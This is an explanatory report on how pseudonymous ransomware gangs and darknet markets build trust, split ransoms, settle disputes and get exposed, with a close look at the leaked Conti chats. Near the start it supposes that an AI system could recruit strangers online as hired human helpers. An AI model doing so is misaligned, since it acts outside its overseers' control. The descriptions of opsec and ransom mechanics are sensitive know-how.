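# Insider leaks and security failures in pseudonymous cybercrime groups and darknet markets

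## How anonymous criminal groups operate online

Pseudonymous cybercrime groups are criminal organisations whose members know one another mostly by nickname and work together mostly for money. Some are ransomware gangs, which use malicious software to lock a victim's data and demand payment for unlocking it. Others run darknet markets, which are trading sites for drugs and other mostly illegal goods. Still others are hacking collectives with no fixed membership. Members often live in different countries and have never met, and they cannot sue a partner who cheats.

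Insiders, rivals and police have exposed the private messages and accounts of enough groups to show, at least in part, how reliable people are when they are recruited online, by nickname, for money. This also matters for AI safety, because an AI system looking for human helpers could probably reach strangers for hire more easily than anyone else.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of organised crime on the internet, reports that more than 120 ransomware brands were active in 2025. Gangs listed 2,139 victims on their websites in the second quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), and the same security company's researchers reported record levels for the third quarter. These victim counts depend on what the gangs choose to post. A victim who pays promptly may never appear, and a gang that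 wants to look busy can post old or invented names.

### Handles, Tor and cryptocurrency

A handle is the nickname a person uses online. Anyone can pick a new one in a minute, but the reputation stays with the old one, so a handle with years of honest dealing behind it is worth money. Toha, one of the longest-lived handles, belongs to the administrator of XSS, a Russian-language crime forum with more than 50,000 members, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a site for investigative reporting on cybercrime. Toha was already a founding member of another forum in 2005. When police in Kyiv arrested a man in July 2025 on suspicion of running XSS, many members posted messages of support for Toha. But Krebs on Security found little agreement about who the arrested man was among longtime members, some of whom had presumably dealt with Toha for years.

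Operational security, or opsec, is the set of habits that keep a person's real identity separate from their handle. Much of it relies on Tor, free software that sends a user's traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers. Each computer has the addresses of only its immediate neighbours, so no single one can connect the user to the site. Tor can also hide where a website is hosted, and the sites that people can reach only through such software make up the darknet, or dark web. Tor hides the origin of a connection, but it doesn't protect users who reveal personal details themselves, such as by mentioning their home town in a chat.

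Payment is usually in cryptocurrency, most often bitcoin. Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, is public and permanent. It carries no names, but anyone can see how much one address sent to another. Once an investigator links an address to a person, every payment through that address becomes evidence. Investigators often make this link through an exchange, where users turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and may have to prove who they are. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, found that members of the ransomware gang Conti sent a large part of their wages to exchanges that check customers' identities. Europol reports growing use of coins designed to resist such tracing.

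### Forums, markets and escrow

Criminals who do not know each other meet on forums such as XSS. Its members bought and sold malware, stolen data, access to hacked systems and ransomware services, and talked over a private messaging server that the forum ran, according to The Record's *Suspected admin of major dark web cybercrime forum arrested in Ukraine*. Europol described the forum as a place to "coordinate, advertise and recruit". The administrator held money for members who did not trust each other and ruled on their disputes. heise online's *Cybercrime hotspot XSS* notes that the forum had a section for these disputes. Investigators estimate that he made €7 million in profit from advertising and facilitation fees, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv* (2025).

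Darknet markets hold buyers' payments in escrow. The buyer pays the market, the seller ships the goods, and the market releases the money once the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer and seller disagree, a moderator decides. EMCDDA and Europol's *Drugs and the darknet* (2017) estimated that about two thirds of the offers on such markets were for drugs. According to Europol, one drug market, Archetyp, had more than 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million in sales when police closed it in June 2025.

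Escrow protects buyers and sellers from each other, but not from whoever holds the money. In an exit scam, a market's operators shut it down and disappear with the deposits. Europol describes these scams as endemic and says administrators increasingly prepare them in advance, to carry out at the first sign of trouble.

### From purchased access to a divided ransom

A ransomware attack usually involves several parties. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who worked with the Yanluowang ransomware group in 2021 and 2022, handled the first stage as an initial access broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* describes such a broker as someone who "specializes in gaining unauthorized access" to organisations' networks and sells that access to other criminals. The access is cheap, with an average asking price of about $671 per victim in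 2025, according to a figure from the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis cited by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

Volkov charged $1,000 in advance and generally took 15 to 20 per cent of any ransom, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025). He received about $94,000 and $162,000 from two ransoms totalling about $1.55 million. Almost all of this money reached him after he had handed over the access, so he depended on his partners to pay him his share when they no longer needed him for that attack, which they did at least twice.

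The buyers of access then move deeper into the victim's network. Internal chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group that appeared around mid-2025, leaked in May 2026 and show this stage in detail. According to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), members explore the network, gain administrator rights, disable security software, copy out valuable data and finally encrypt the systems. They can then threaten both to withhold the decryption key and to publish the stolen data on a leak site, a website where a gang names victims who have not paid and posts their files. Europol finds that the threat of publication now puts more pressure on many victims, because companies have become better at recovering from data loss.

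Attackers then pressure their victims to pay. Executives at firms hit by Yanluowang received harassing phone calls while the attackers flooded the firms' networks with traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*. The two sides then negotiate the ransom. In one case, The Gentlemen demanded $250,000 and received about $190,000. Some victims hire a professional negotiator, who may betray them. Angelo Martino, a negotiator in Florida, passed his clients' confidential information to their attackers so that they could raise the price.

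Martino also carried out attacks himself, with two other Americans from the security industry, and their case illustrates how ransoms are usually divided. They worked under ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS), in which operators supply the ransomware, leak site and payment system, while outsiders called affiliates choose and attack the victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three agreed to give the administrators of the ALPHV BlackCat programme 20 per cent of each ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million. At that rate, the administrators' share was roughly $240,000 and the affiliates' was $960,000, or $320,000 each if they divided it equally.

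The same proportions appear on the blockchain. Gray and colleagues examined 32 bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for Conti. From 17 of them, the money moved immediately to two wallets, split by an exact percentage, which the researchers interpreted as the gang and an affiliate taking their shares. The gang's share ranged from 5 to 40 per cent and was most often 20 per cent, at nine addresses. For Ryuk, the ransomware that the same people are thought to have run before Conti, the most common share was 35 per cent.

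Newer programmes offer affiliates an even larger share. Qilin, the dominant programme in 2025, pays them 80 to 85 per cent of each ransom, according to Europol. The Gentlemen advertised 90 per cent, though several affiliates who worked on the same intrusion often split that share. The Ryuk and Conti samples are small, but the rise in affiliates' shares makes sense because programmes compete for people who can break into companies, and those people can move to another programme.

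### Four kinds of group

Gangs that pay salaries resemble companies. At Conti, managers hired programmers and system administrators, set them tasks and paid them wages. Staff in such gangs depend on their employer for income and may know little about the rest of the business. Conti also shared ransoms with affiliates, so a single gang can use both arrangements.

An affiliate programme is more like a franchise, in which the operator keeps affiliates mainly through useful software and the promise of payment. Admission can be easy. When LockBit, once the largest programme, relaunched in September 2025, it asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Europol distinguishes such open programmes from semi-closed ones, which select their affiliates, and from closed groups such as Cl0p, whose members have probably worked together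 for years and carry out attacks themselves. A programme with many victims may have few people running it. The Gentlemen listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, but Check Point Research could identify only nine accounts talking to one another in the part of the leak it obtained. The group's administrator ran the servers, wrote the ransomware, assigned targets, paid people and took part in attacks.

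A darknet market has a small staff and very many customers. Administrators and moderators run the site, sellers pay to use it, and buyers may visit only once. They all depend on the site's escrow and reviews, but few are colleagues in the ordinary sense.

Loose collectives have no payroll or fixed formula for dividing money. People join informally through chat channels, take part in a particular attack and argue about credit afterwards. One example is Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, an alleged alliance of three mostly English-speaking collectives that emerged in August 2025. The boundaries of such groups are hard to define. Europol notes that some Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters members also appear tied to channels of The Com, a wider network involved in violence and child exploitation.

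A group's name is also a poor guide to who is in it. Groups often rebrand, closing one public name and continuing under another with many of the same people. Europol sees some of the same administrators and affiliates in successive ransomware brands.

### How groups come to light

An insider leak occurs when someone with legitimate access to a group's private records publishes them. Outsiders can also expose these records by breaking in. A rival may do this for revenge or money, and a security researcher may do it to warn victims. In May 2026, an unknown seller offered data hacked from The Gentlemen for $10,000 in bitcoin. It can be hard for observers to tell a leak from a break-in. Gray and colleagues attribute the 2022 publication of Conti's chats to a Ukrainian security researcher angered by Russia's invasion, but that description alone does not show whether he was inside the group or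 had broken into its servers.

Police can join a forum under pseudonyms, turn a member into an informant, or seize its servers and the data on them. In December 2023 the FBI seized several ALPHV websites and developed a tool that unlocked victims' files. The Justice Department estimates that the tool saved victims about $99 million in ransoms.

The remaining route, which needs no access to the group, is for an investigator to find a trace that connects a handle to a person, such as an old email address or a payment. The most famous case is the 2013 identification of the operator of Silk Road, an early drug market. In Volkov's case, the FBI followed ransom money along the blockchain to accounts that he and a partner reportedly owned. Members of the underground also look for such traces and use them for doxxing, or publishing the real identity behind a handle.

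These routes do not expose all groups equally. Europol observes that closed groups buy fewer services from other criminals and so appear less often in seized or leaked data. Most evidence about loyalty in online criminal groups comes from those that had many outside partners or had already failed to protect themselves, and quiet groups whose members trust each other are probably underrepresented.

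### Secrecy, loyalty and impunity

Keeping a secret, staying loyal to partners and escaping punishment are separate achievements, and people often manage one without the others. A group can therefore be exposed even though its members were loyal, and an operator can remain free even after his secrets get out.

An administrator who empties the escrow accounts and vanishes betrays everyone who relied on him while keeping his own identity secret. A milder form of disloyalty is leaving. The founder of The Gentlemen had been an affiliate of Qilin, and Check Point Research reports that he left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, then built a competing programme. Volkov, by contrast, was exposed without anyone betraying him. Investigators identified him partly through payments his partners had made to him in good faith, then uncovered the accounts he used to talk to them.

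Punishment depends heavily on where a person is. An operator who stays in a safe haven, a country that does not arrest or extradite people for attacks on foreigners, can avoid arrest even after he is identified. The operator of the ransomware brand Devman, known as Tramp, went onto Interpol's wanted list under his real name in January 2026, which shows that police believed they had identified him but had not caught him. Volkov lived in Russia while he was selling access, but police arrested him in Rome, and he is now serving 81 months in an American prison. South Korea extradited Evgenii Ptitsyn, a Russian who administered the Phobos ransomware, to the United States, where he appeared in court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Ransomware Administrator Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*.

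## What makes members cooperate without knowing each other

Someone who buys stolen card data from a stranger on a forum has little protection if the data never arrives. The buyer can't go to court, doesn't know the seller's name and probably lives too far away to threaten him in person. The seller can drop his handle and register a new one the same afternoon. This also hurts honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from cheats who recently abandoned their old handles.

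In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) asked how criminals cooperate without knowing each other. Lusthaus, a sociologist at Oxford, did fieldwork in 20 countries over seven years and interviewed almost 250 people, including 72 law enforcement agents, 97 security professionals and 20 former cybercriminals. He chose retired or arrested offenders partly because they had less reason to lie. The sample probably favours people who did well enough to have a career to describe over those who lost their money early and left. He also studied court documents and the leaked archive of Darkode, a closed English-language crime forum that ran from 2008 until police shut it in 2015.

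The economist Douglass North argued that people usually benefit from cooperating when they deal repeatedly with a small group and know each other's past behavior, but that cooperation is hard to sustain among many strangers who may meet only once. Building on this argument, Lusthaus concludes that forums overcame the problem mainly through reputation and enforcement, which ordinary merchants have used for centuries.

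### Reputation

Two people can build trust by trading more than once. Ivan, a former malware trader from Eastern Europe, told Lusthaus that after a couple of successful deals a partner is unlikely to disappear, because he will earn more by continuing. That depends on how much he could steal and how much he expects to earn. Suppose a seller makes $100 on each honest sale and expects 50 more sales. Cheating would cost him $5,000 in future profit, so he would lose by running off with a $1,000 payment but gain by running off with $30,000. If he plans to quit next week, he has almost no future profit to lose, and even the $1,000 is tempting.

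Forums help people who have never dealt with each other cooperate by keeping a record that everyone can read. The chat channels of the 1990s kept no such record. On Darkode, each profile showed when the member had joined and how many posts and reputation points he had, and buyers left written reviews of sellers. Scott, a North American former cybercriminal, compared the reviews to eBay's and gave most weight to those from people he already trusted.

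The work of the sociologist Diego Gambetta, on which Lusthaus draws, helps explain why such details persuade people. Gambetta defines a signal as something a person displays on purpose to change what others believe. It is hard to know when to believe a signal, because a cheat would like to display it too. A record of five years of satisfied customers is much harder to fake than a written claim to be honest, and someone who has that record loses more by cheating.

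The largest quantitative evidence comes from darknet markets. *Get Rich or Keep Tryin'* (Booij, Verburgh and colleagues, 2021) traced sellers across archived pages from about 90 markets between 2011 and 2015, and used buyers' feedback to estimate their sales. Of the 2,925 separate careers it found, about 80 per cent lasted four months on average and produced very few sales. Fifty sellers, fewer than 2 per cent, had long careers with dominant sales, and they took at least $50.8 million, or 31 per cent of all the revenue in the data. One would expect this if buyers stick to names they know, but it doesn't prove that reputation made the difference, because the successful sellers may also have had better goods or more stock.

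Sellers with good reputations can also charge more. In *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus*, Cushing and Griffin found methamphetamine at $9.57 a gram from a seller at trust level 3 and $140.07 a gram from one at level 9. But they compared only a handful of listings, and a gap that wide probably also reflects differences in package size or purity.

### Why a trusted handle is dangerous

A handle has to stay in use for members to trust it, but longer use also leaves more evidence. Booij and colleagues call this the "identification dilemma". Sellers who use one name everywhere can build a reputation, but they also leave a record that police can trace. Changing names often is safer, but it forces sellers to rebuild their reputation each time.

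A darknet seller usually publishes a PGP key, a block of text that buyers use to encrypt messages to him. Only the holder of the matching secret key can read them. If a market closes and an impostor takes the seller's name on the next one, the real seller can prove who he is by decrypting a message. But anyone can also use the published key to link all of his accounts, which is how Booij and colleagues traced the 2,925 careers.

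Many sellers accept the risk. After police closed the markets AlphaBay and Hansa, about 60 per cent of the sellers who joined the forum of Dream Market, a rival, kept their old identity, according to earlier research that Booij and colleagues summarise. Two thirds of those kept the same name and key.

Criminals also check each other's histories before a deal by reading old posts and looking for past memberships. Some break into a prospective partner's email. Investigators can read the same posts years later. The XSS administrator's handle, Toha, had been in use for about 20 years when police made an arrest in 2025. Such a long record reassured customers, but it also gave police more time to find a mistake.

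### Vouching

More exclusive forums commonly admit a newcomer only if at least two existing members vouch for him. On some, a sponsor whose recruit cheats people must repay the victims or lose his own membership. The newcomer relies on the sponsor's reputation, so the sponsor has a reason to be careful about whom he vouches for.

Applicants to the forum Darkode needed one sponsor, or an interview if they had none. According to Lusthaus, the criminologist Benoît Dupont and co-authors analysed 344 introductions posted there and found that more than 90 per cent mentioned a sponsor. The forum's four administrators had issued 38 per cent of the invitations, and about 95 per cent of the applications with a known outcome succeeded. Lusthaus suggests that the real selection happened earlier, when a trusted member decided whom to invite.

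That is plausible, but the filter still missed a lot. Members suspected that police and security companies had got in, and many disputes followed among the people admitted. The administrators also broke the published procedure when it suited them, as when they admitted a prominent criminal known as J.P. Morgan over other members' objections. Vouching also means that one bad admission can lead to others, because an undercover officer who becomes a member may be able to sponsor colleagues.

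### Escrow and deposits

Forums also offer escrow. An administrator usually holds the money, for a fee of 3 to 5 per cent. Scott gave a $30,000 purchase of stolen card data as an example of a deal worth protecting this way.

Escrow seems to work fairly well on forums, since the people who hold the money are often veterans whose income depends on their reputation. Maksym, a Ukrainian security professional, told Lusthaus that theft by one of them would be like a "nuclear explosion". Lusthaus notes that escrow looks less reliable on drug markets, where exit scams are relatively common. This may be because a market holds thousands of payments at once, so its operator has far more to gain from a single theft.

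A deposit works more like a bond. A ransomware operator who wants affiliates leaves money with a forum's administrator, who can use it to compensate them if the operator doesn't pay. REvil, one of the biggest programmes of its time, deposited $1 million in bitcoin in 2020, according to Cronache della Campania (2021). The deposit showed recruits that the gang was already rich and that it trusted the administrator with its own money. A fraudster with no capital could not have done the same. But affiliates are protected only up to the amount of the deposit, and a successful programme soon owes them far more.

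### Affiliates take DarkSide to court

Forums that settle disputes usually do so in a section called "Court" or "Arbitrage". Analyst1's *Dark Web* describes how the accuser opens a thread with a summary of the claim and the defendant's nickname and contact details, and supplies evidence such as chat logs and screenshots. Other members may add testimony. An arbitrator then decides the case. The main sanction is a ban, which destroys the reputation attached to the handle. According to SecurityWeek's *Money, Reputations at Stake in Dark Web Courtrooms*, most defendants accept the verdict, especially those with a good reputation to protect.

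One of the best-documented cases is DarkSide, the ransomware programme behind the May 2021 attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. DarkSide started recruiting on the XSS forum in November 2020. It promised affiliates 75 per cent of ransoms below $500,000, rising to 90 per cent of those above $5 million, according to Creative Collaboration's *Hear ye, DarkSide! This honorable ransomware court is now in session* (2021). It also deposited 22 bitcoins with the forum's administrator, according to Vumetric's *DarkSide affiliates claim gang's bitcoin deposit on hacker forum* (2021).

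About a week after the attack, DarkSide announced that it was closing, KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported. It said that its servers were gone and that someone had drained the account it used to pay affiliates. It promised affiliates the decryption tools for victims who had not yet paid, so that they could keep negotiating on their own. It also promised to compensate everyone else from the deposit by about 23 May.

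*A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021) published the first claim, which appeared on XSS on 14 May. The claimant posted from a new account, qwerty1, "for my own safety". He wrote that a victim had paid and that DarkSide owed him 80 per cent, but its support staff had told him they could no longer reach the money. He gave the sums to the administrator in private, and DarkSide didn't contest the claim. The administrator then reminded everyone of the rules, under which he would divide the deposit proportionally among the claimants and handle repayment within seven days. He asked anyone else with a claim to come forward.

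Several affiliates did, and Threatpost reported that the security company Huntress watched administrators settle claims and pay them out of the deposit. But another self-described affiliate got nothing from his claim on a Russian-language forum where DarkSide had recruited. DarkSide denied knowing him. He could not name the victim, and he said he had no chat logs because DarkSide had shut everything down. The arbitrator could not approve the claim, and the man publicly accused DarkSide of an exit scam. The forum banned DarkSide shortly afterwards, as Dissent (2021) recounts in *Secret Chats Show How Cybergang Became a Ransomware Powerhouse*.

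So the system did pay some people, but under favourable conditions. The money was already out of DarkSide's hands, and DarkSide agreed to its use. The deposit was also small, worth about $900,000 at the time, while DarkSide had taken at least $60 million in its first seven months. An affiliate owed 80 per cent of a single $5 million ransom could have claimed $4 million, more than four times the whole deposit.

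Some observers doubted that the proceedings were sincere. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, pointed out that forum members know police and journalists are reading, and may write some posts to mislead them. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* raised the possibility that the closure was a way to cheat affiliates. The Department of Justice later seized 63.7 bitcoins of the Colonial ransom, worth about $2.3 million, but that doesn't establish who emptied DarkSide's payment account in May.

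On the day of the first claim in the case, XSS and its rival Exploit both banned ransomware programmes, which were attracting too much attention, and forum courts stopped hearing ransomware gangs' disputes. That October, the court quickly dismissed a $12,000 claim against Conti, according to Candid.Technology's *Dark web court for cybercriminals*.

### Salaries, friends and hostages

Groups that work together every day can rely less on forums. Conti paid much of its staff regular wages, which split a long collaboration into short periods. The worker risks a few weeks of unpaid labour and the employer risks a few weeks of pay. Either can end the arrangement, and wages keep people in the group only as long as it keeps paying them.

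Others avoid anonymity by working with people they know in person. Lusthaus found that this is more common than people might expect from the stereotype of the lone hacker, and that some groups have offices and look much like small technology firms. Friends and neighbours know each other's names and families, so a cheat can't vanish by changing his handle, and he can be physically threatened. But if police arrest one member, he can identify the others.

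Gambetta sees a benefit in this exposure. He writes that showing one's face among people who must hide their identities is "like giving a hostage". The partner could now use it to harm the person who revealed it, which makes that person's promise to behave more believable. If both sides do this, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other. Online partners can do the same with real names or records of past crimes.

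The arrangement is fragile. A name may be false, and exposure is a weaker threat to someone living in a safe haven. An arrest can also reverse the incentive, since one partner can now offer prosecutors the secrets that kept both loyal. Carrying out the threat doesn't recover any money. In one case that PortSwigger reports, a victim took revenge by publishing a scammer's address, phone number and relatives' information, which used up whatever leverage the victim had.

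### How much honour there is among thieves

Lusthaus makes a good case that the underground is more orderly than the proverb "there is no honour among thieves" implies. Before forums existed, most people who committed cybercrime for money worked alone. Once forums offered lasting identities and some enforcement, trade grew and became specialised. A former spammer called Dave, who now works in legitimate business, told Lusthaus that companies with contracts had cheated him more often than criminals had.

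Lusthaus and Dupont coded 160 complaints from Darkode, a supposedly elite forum. The most common complaint was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. The median loss was $300. Administrators took some part in almost 80 per cent of the cases, but only 20 ended in a ban, 15 (fewer than one in ten) in a recorded repayment and 2 in a suspension. The other 123 had no clear outcome of these kinds. Few of the accused held senior rank. Senior members had more to lose by cheating, but junior members may also have been afraid to accuse them.

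The same thing happens on larger forums. Exploit had accumulated about 2,500 reported scams and XSS about 760, according to Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*. Over 12 months, Sophos researchers counted roughly 600 scams on Exploit, XSS and BreachForums that cost criminals more than $2.5 million in total, or about $4,200 each, according to Manila Bulletin's *Cybercriminals scam each other out of millions of dollars* (2022). Nobody knows how many deals went smoothly in the same period, so these figures can't give a rate of cheating. Lusthaus points out that legal auction sites have plenty of fraud too.

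The evidence suggests that strangers can do modest, repeated business with each other and treat some losses as a cost of the trade. They have much less protection when a great deal of money depends on one deal, when a partner is about to leave, or when the only proof is on the partner's server. They also depend heavily on whoever runs the forum. After the XSS arrest, distrust spread at once among the forum's members and many moved to a new one, DamageLib, according to *XSS Forum Takedown Results in Cybercriminal Migration to DamageLib, Study Says* (Apostol, 2025).

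## Leaked chats from Conti and Black Basta

Forum disputes reveal little about daily life inside a gang that pays its own staff. The best evidence comes from two releases of private chats, Conti's in February 2022 and Black Basta's in February 2025. Some of the same people appear in both. One of Conti's teams founded Black Basta in 2022, according to Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025), and the team's leader, known as Tramp, ran the new gang.

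Journalists and security companies have often attributed the Conti and Black Basta leaks to insiders. That is probably wrong for Conti, and nobody has established it for Black Basta.

### Conti declares for Russia

Conti extorted at least $180 million in 2021, according to a Chainalysis estimate cited by The Intercept. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the gang announced its "full support of Russian government" on its leak site. It threatened to strike the critical infrastructure of anyone who attacked Russia. Hours later it posted a milder version, in which it denied supporting any government.

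This was a strange risk for a business with staff on both sides of the war. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), Alex Holden of the security company Hold Security said that the gang included Ukrainians and that the leak might never have happened if the gang had stayed out of politics. LockBit, which also had Ukrainian members, announced that it was apolitical and interested only in money.

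It isn't clear whether Conti's leaders approved the statement. The Record's *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukraine member* (2022) attributed it to them, but the boss, known as Stern, had been silent since about mid-January. According to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, a negotiator called Tinker later told Tramp that someone from another Conti team had posted the first version, and that he himself had softened it but the change had not helped.

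Members also argued about the war. In the general chatroom, Patrick, a Russian in Australia, repeated Vladimir Putin's justifications for the invasion and hoped that Kyiv would fall by evening. Biggie replied that the only result would be deaths, and Kermit asked why Patrick hadn't volunteered to fight. About 160 people had access to the room, but only a handful wrote in it that month, so the exchange is weak evidence of what most members thought.

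### Why the message counts differ

Two days after the statement, someone emailed files to journalists and researchers, and a new Twitter account called ContiLeaks began posting links to Conti's data. The first release contained 393 files with 60,694 messages, according to Computing's *Ukrainian hacker leaks Conti ransomware internal chats after gang sides with Russia*. Each file covered one day's messages on Jabber, a chat system that Conti ran on its own server. The messages dated from January 2021 to 27 February 2022.

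More files followed over the next few days. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022), a report by a threat intelligence company, describes another batch of Jabber logs, from June to November 2020, and logs from six servers running Rocket.Chat, a group-chat program. Gray and colleagues counted 168,624 Jabber messages from 463 accounts and 88,110 Rocket.Chat messages from 248 accounts. The often-quoted figure of "over 168,000" covers only the Jabber messages, and the total is nearly 257,000.

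Subtracting the first release from the Jabber total leaves about 108,000 messages, most or all of them from five months of 2020. Conti's members sent far fewer messages on Jabber in the following 13 months, but KELA found that they had moved most of their technical conversations to Rocket.Chat towards 2021.

ContiLeaks also published training documents, source code and passwords. The chats have gaps, and members had encrypted some messages, but the chats are almost certainly real. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future, who had dealt with Conti before, vouched for them on the first day. Gray and colleagues found that bitcoin addresses in the chats had received money from known Conti ransom addresses.

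The conversations revealed many victims who had kept quiet. KELA found more than 40 companies that Conti had attacked and named on its leak site, and more than 50 that it had attacked but never named, most likely because they had paid. Counting victims from the leak site would therefore have missed more than half of this sample.

The Conti chats also contained hints of contact with the Russian state. In April 2021 a manager called Mango discussed files stolen from a journalist at Bellingcat, an investigative group that had looked into the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Mango asked a colleague, "are we patriots or what?" The Intercept concluded that Russian intelligence had apparently approached members at least once, but that Conti was an independent criminal business with no formal ties to the government.

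### Departments, wages and fines

Conti had a human resources department, performance reviews and several physical offices, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). Coders wrote the malware, testers checked whether security products caught it, and "crypters" altered it to evade detection. System administrators ran the servers. A separate team of hackers broke further into victims' networks, and researchers then looked up each victim's revenue so that negotiators could set the ransom. Demands were usually 1 to 3 per cent of annual revenue, according to KELA.

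Conti paid most employees $1,000 to $2,000 a month in bitcoin, on the 1st and the 15th, according to Krebs on Security (2022). They worked five days a week in staggered shifts so someone was always on duty. A budget that Mango sent to Stern lists 81 people in five teams at a total of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. The size of the whole gang is harder to establish. Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July, while KELA puts the number that month above 100.

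Negotiators instead earned a commission of 0.5 to 1 per cent of each ransom. People near the top earned far more than the salaried staff. Gray and colleagues traced about $1.2 million to addresses that Tramp appeared to claim as his own and $470,000 to Mango's, and both totals are probably incomplete.

Conti's recruiters looked for most of their candidates on ordinary Russian job sites. To find developers, they bought software that searched one site's CV database without the site's permission. They removed names before passing CVs to managers, but they sometimes forgot, and a career history could be enough to identify the person anyway. When REvil, a rival group, advertised jobs in the forum thread about its $1 million deposit, applicants publicly posted their contact details, and Conti's recruiters collected them to send their own offers.

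Some recruits did not know they were joining a criminal group. An interviewer told one candidate that the company made software for penetration testers, who break into clients' systems legally to find weaknesses. A programmer called Zulas probably built part of Trickbot, the malware that gave Conti access to many networks. He had no idea what his program did, and his manager told him it was for analysing advertisements. Other workers asked why they had to accept payment in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer.

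Stern had a method for keeping such people. A coder would work on one module without seeing the whole project, and when he understood what it was, Conti would offer him a raise. By then he had worked for some time without getting into trouble, so his only remaining objections were moral. Stern said most people stayed, though he had an obvious interest in believing this, and Krebs on Security found high turnover among low-level staff. Still, the chats suggest that an employer can recruit people into crime gradually.

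Managers fined coders for poor work, and one employee lost $100 for missing a payment. The fines paid for an employee-of-the-month award worth half the winner's salary. When fines didn't motivate people enough, managers threatened to dismiss them.

Employees complained about working for days without sleep and about managers who ignored their requests for leave. Mango reported that when Conti advertised jobs at $2,000 a month on crime forums, commenters accused it of recruiting "galley slaves". Competing gangs openly approached its senior people. Some long-serving colleagues became friends, lending each other money and drinking wine together with their families. But for many of the others, the job was monotonous and badly paid, and they usually quit.

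### What "Money Over Morals" found

Gray and colleagues used the chats to reconstruct Conti's finances. They extracted all 666 bitcoin addresses that members posted and read the ten messages before and after each one to work out its purpose. Three of the researchers, helped by a native Russian speaker's knowledge of criminal slang, labelled the addresses as salary, reimbursement, ransom and so on. To check consistency, three people independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen posts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

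Blockchain records then showed how much money each address had received. Conti's expenses came to $31.2 million, of which at least $21.9 million was salaries. Income was harder to find, because members mostly arranged ransoms with victims through a separate portal. The chats contained only five ransom addresses, which had received $3.4 million.

The researchers therefore worked backwards from the addresses in the chats to the places the money had come from. They treated an address as a likely ransom address if it met three conditions:

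- It had sent money, directly or through others, to an address in the chats.
- It had split its money by an exact multiple of 5 per cent, as an operator and an affiliate would.
- More than 99 per cent of its funds had come from a reputable exchange, or from one large group of addresses that had funded many known ransoms.

This method found 75 new addresses, which had received $83.9 million. The researchers assigned addresses first active before March 2020 to Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, and the rest, which had received $57.4 million, to Conti. Adding ransoms that were already known brought Conti's total to $77.9 million, two and a half times its expenses.

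The difference is not profit, however, because affiliates took much of the ransom money. If Conti had kept its most common share, 20 per cent, of every ransom, it would have received only about $15.6 million of the $77.9 million, half of what it spent. Either it kept considerably more of some ransoms, or the researchers missed a lot of its income. The researchers think the second explanation is likely, and the Chainalysis estimate of $180 million for 2021 alone also suggests it.

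### Who released Conti's chats

On the first day, The Record reported that an angry member of the gang, believed to be Ukrainian, had hacked the gang's chat server. It attributed the claim that a member had rebelled to a source called FellowSecurity, but did not explain how FellowSecurity knew. Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) inferred from the amount of material that the leaker was probably a very senior member or a coalition of disgruntled affiliates.

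Holden, however, said the leaker was a Ukrainian researcher with access to the gang's systems whose name could not be shared, according to TechCentral.ie's *Conti ransomware gang data leaked by Ukrainian cyber researcher* (2022). IAPP's *Russian intelligence-linked ransomware gang has chat logs leaked* (2022) relayed a report that a researcher had "infiltrated" the group, which could mean breaking into a server or joining under false pretences.

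The best evidence comes from Lyngaas's *‘I can fight with a keyboard’*, an interview that CNN published a month later with a Ukrainian computer specialist whom the article calls Danylo. Danylo said he first got into the group's computers in 2016, watched its members for years and passed information to European police. A Russian airstrike had landed near a relative's house, and Conti's statement made him decide to publish. CNN reviewed evidence that he had access to the ContiLeaks account and to a website for sharing the data.

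That makes it very likely that Danylo was the leaker, but it doesn't show how he got the files, which he declined to explain in detail. A former member could also have controlled the same Twitter account. The files offer some support for his story. KELA notes that most of the Jabber logs are conversations between two people, which an ordinary affiliate could not have copied from his own account. Whoever took them needed access to the server, so if the leaker worked for Conti, he was more likely an administrator than an unhappy affiliate.

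If Danylo is telling the truth, he had access four years before the name Conti existed, and he kept it after the gang rebranded and despite its attempts at internal security. Several times, the gang dismissed many employees as a precaution after a breach, but this could not have removed an outsider who was reading the server.

Danylo describes an intrusion rather than an insider leak. If his account is accurate, the release is evidence of poor security, and there is no evidence that any of Conti's Ukrainian employees betrayed it by publishing these chats. Rapid7 reports that some members sided with Ukraine, which caused conflict, but that does not show that any of them leaked the chats. Conti did suffer an apparent insider leak in 2021, when an affiliate published its attack manual in a dispute over pay.

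Three years after CNN's interview, The Record's *Black Basta is latest ransomware group to be hit by leak* still gave the earlier version, describing the person who exposed Conti as a Ukrainian affiliate.
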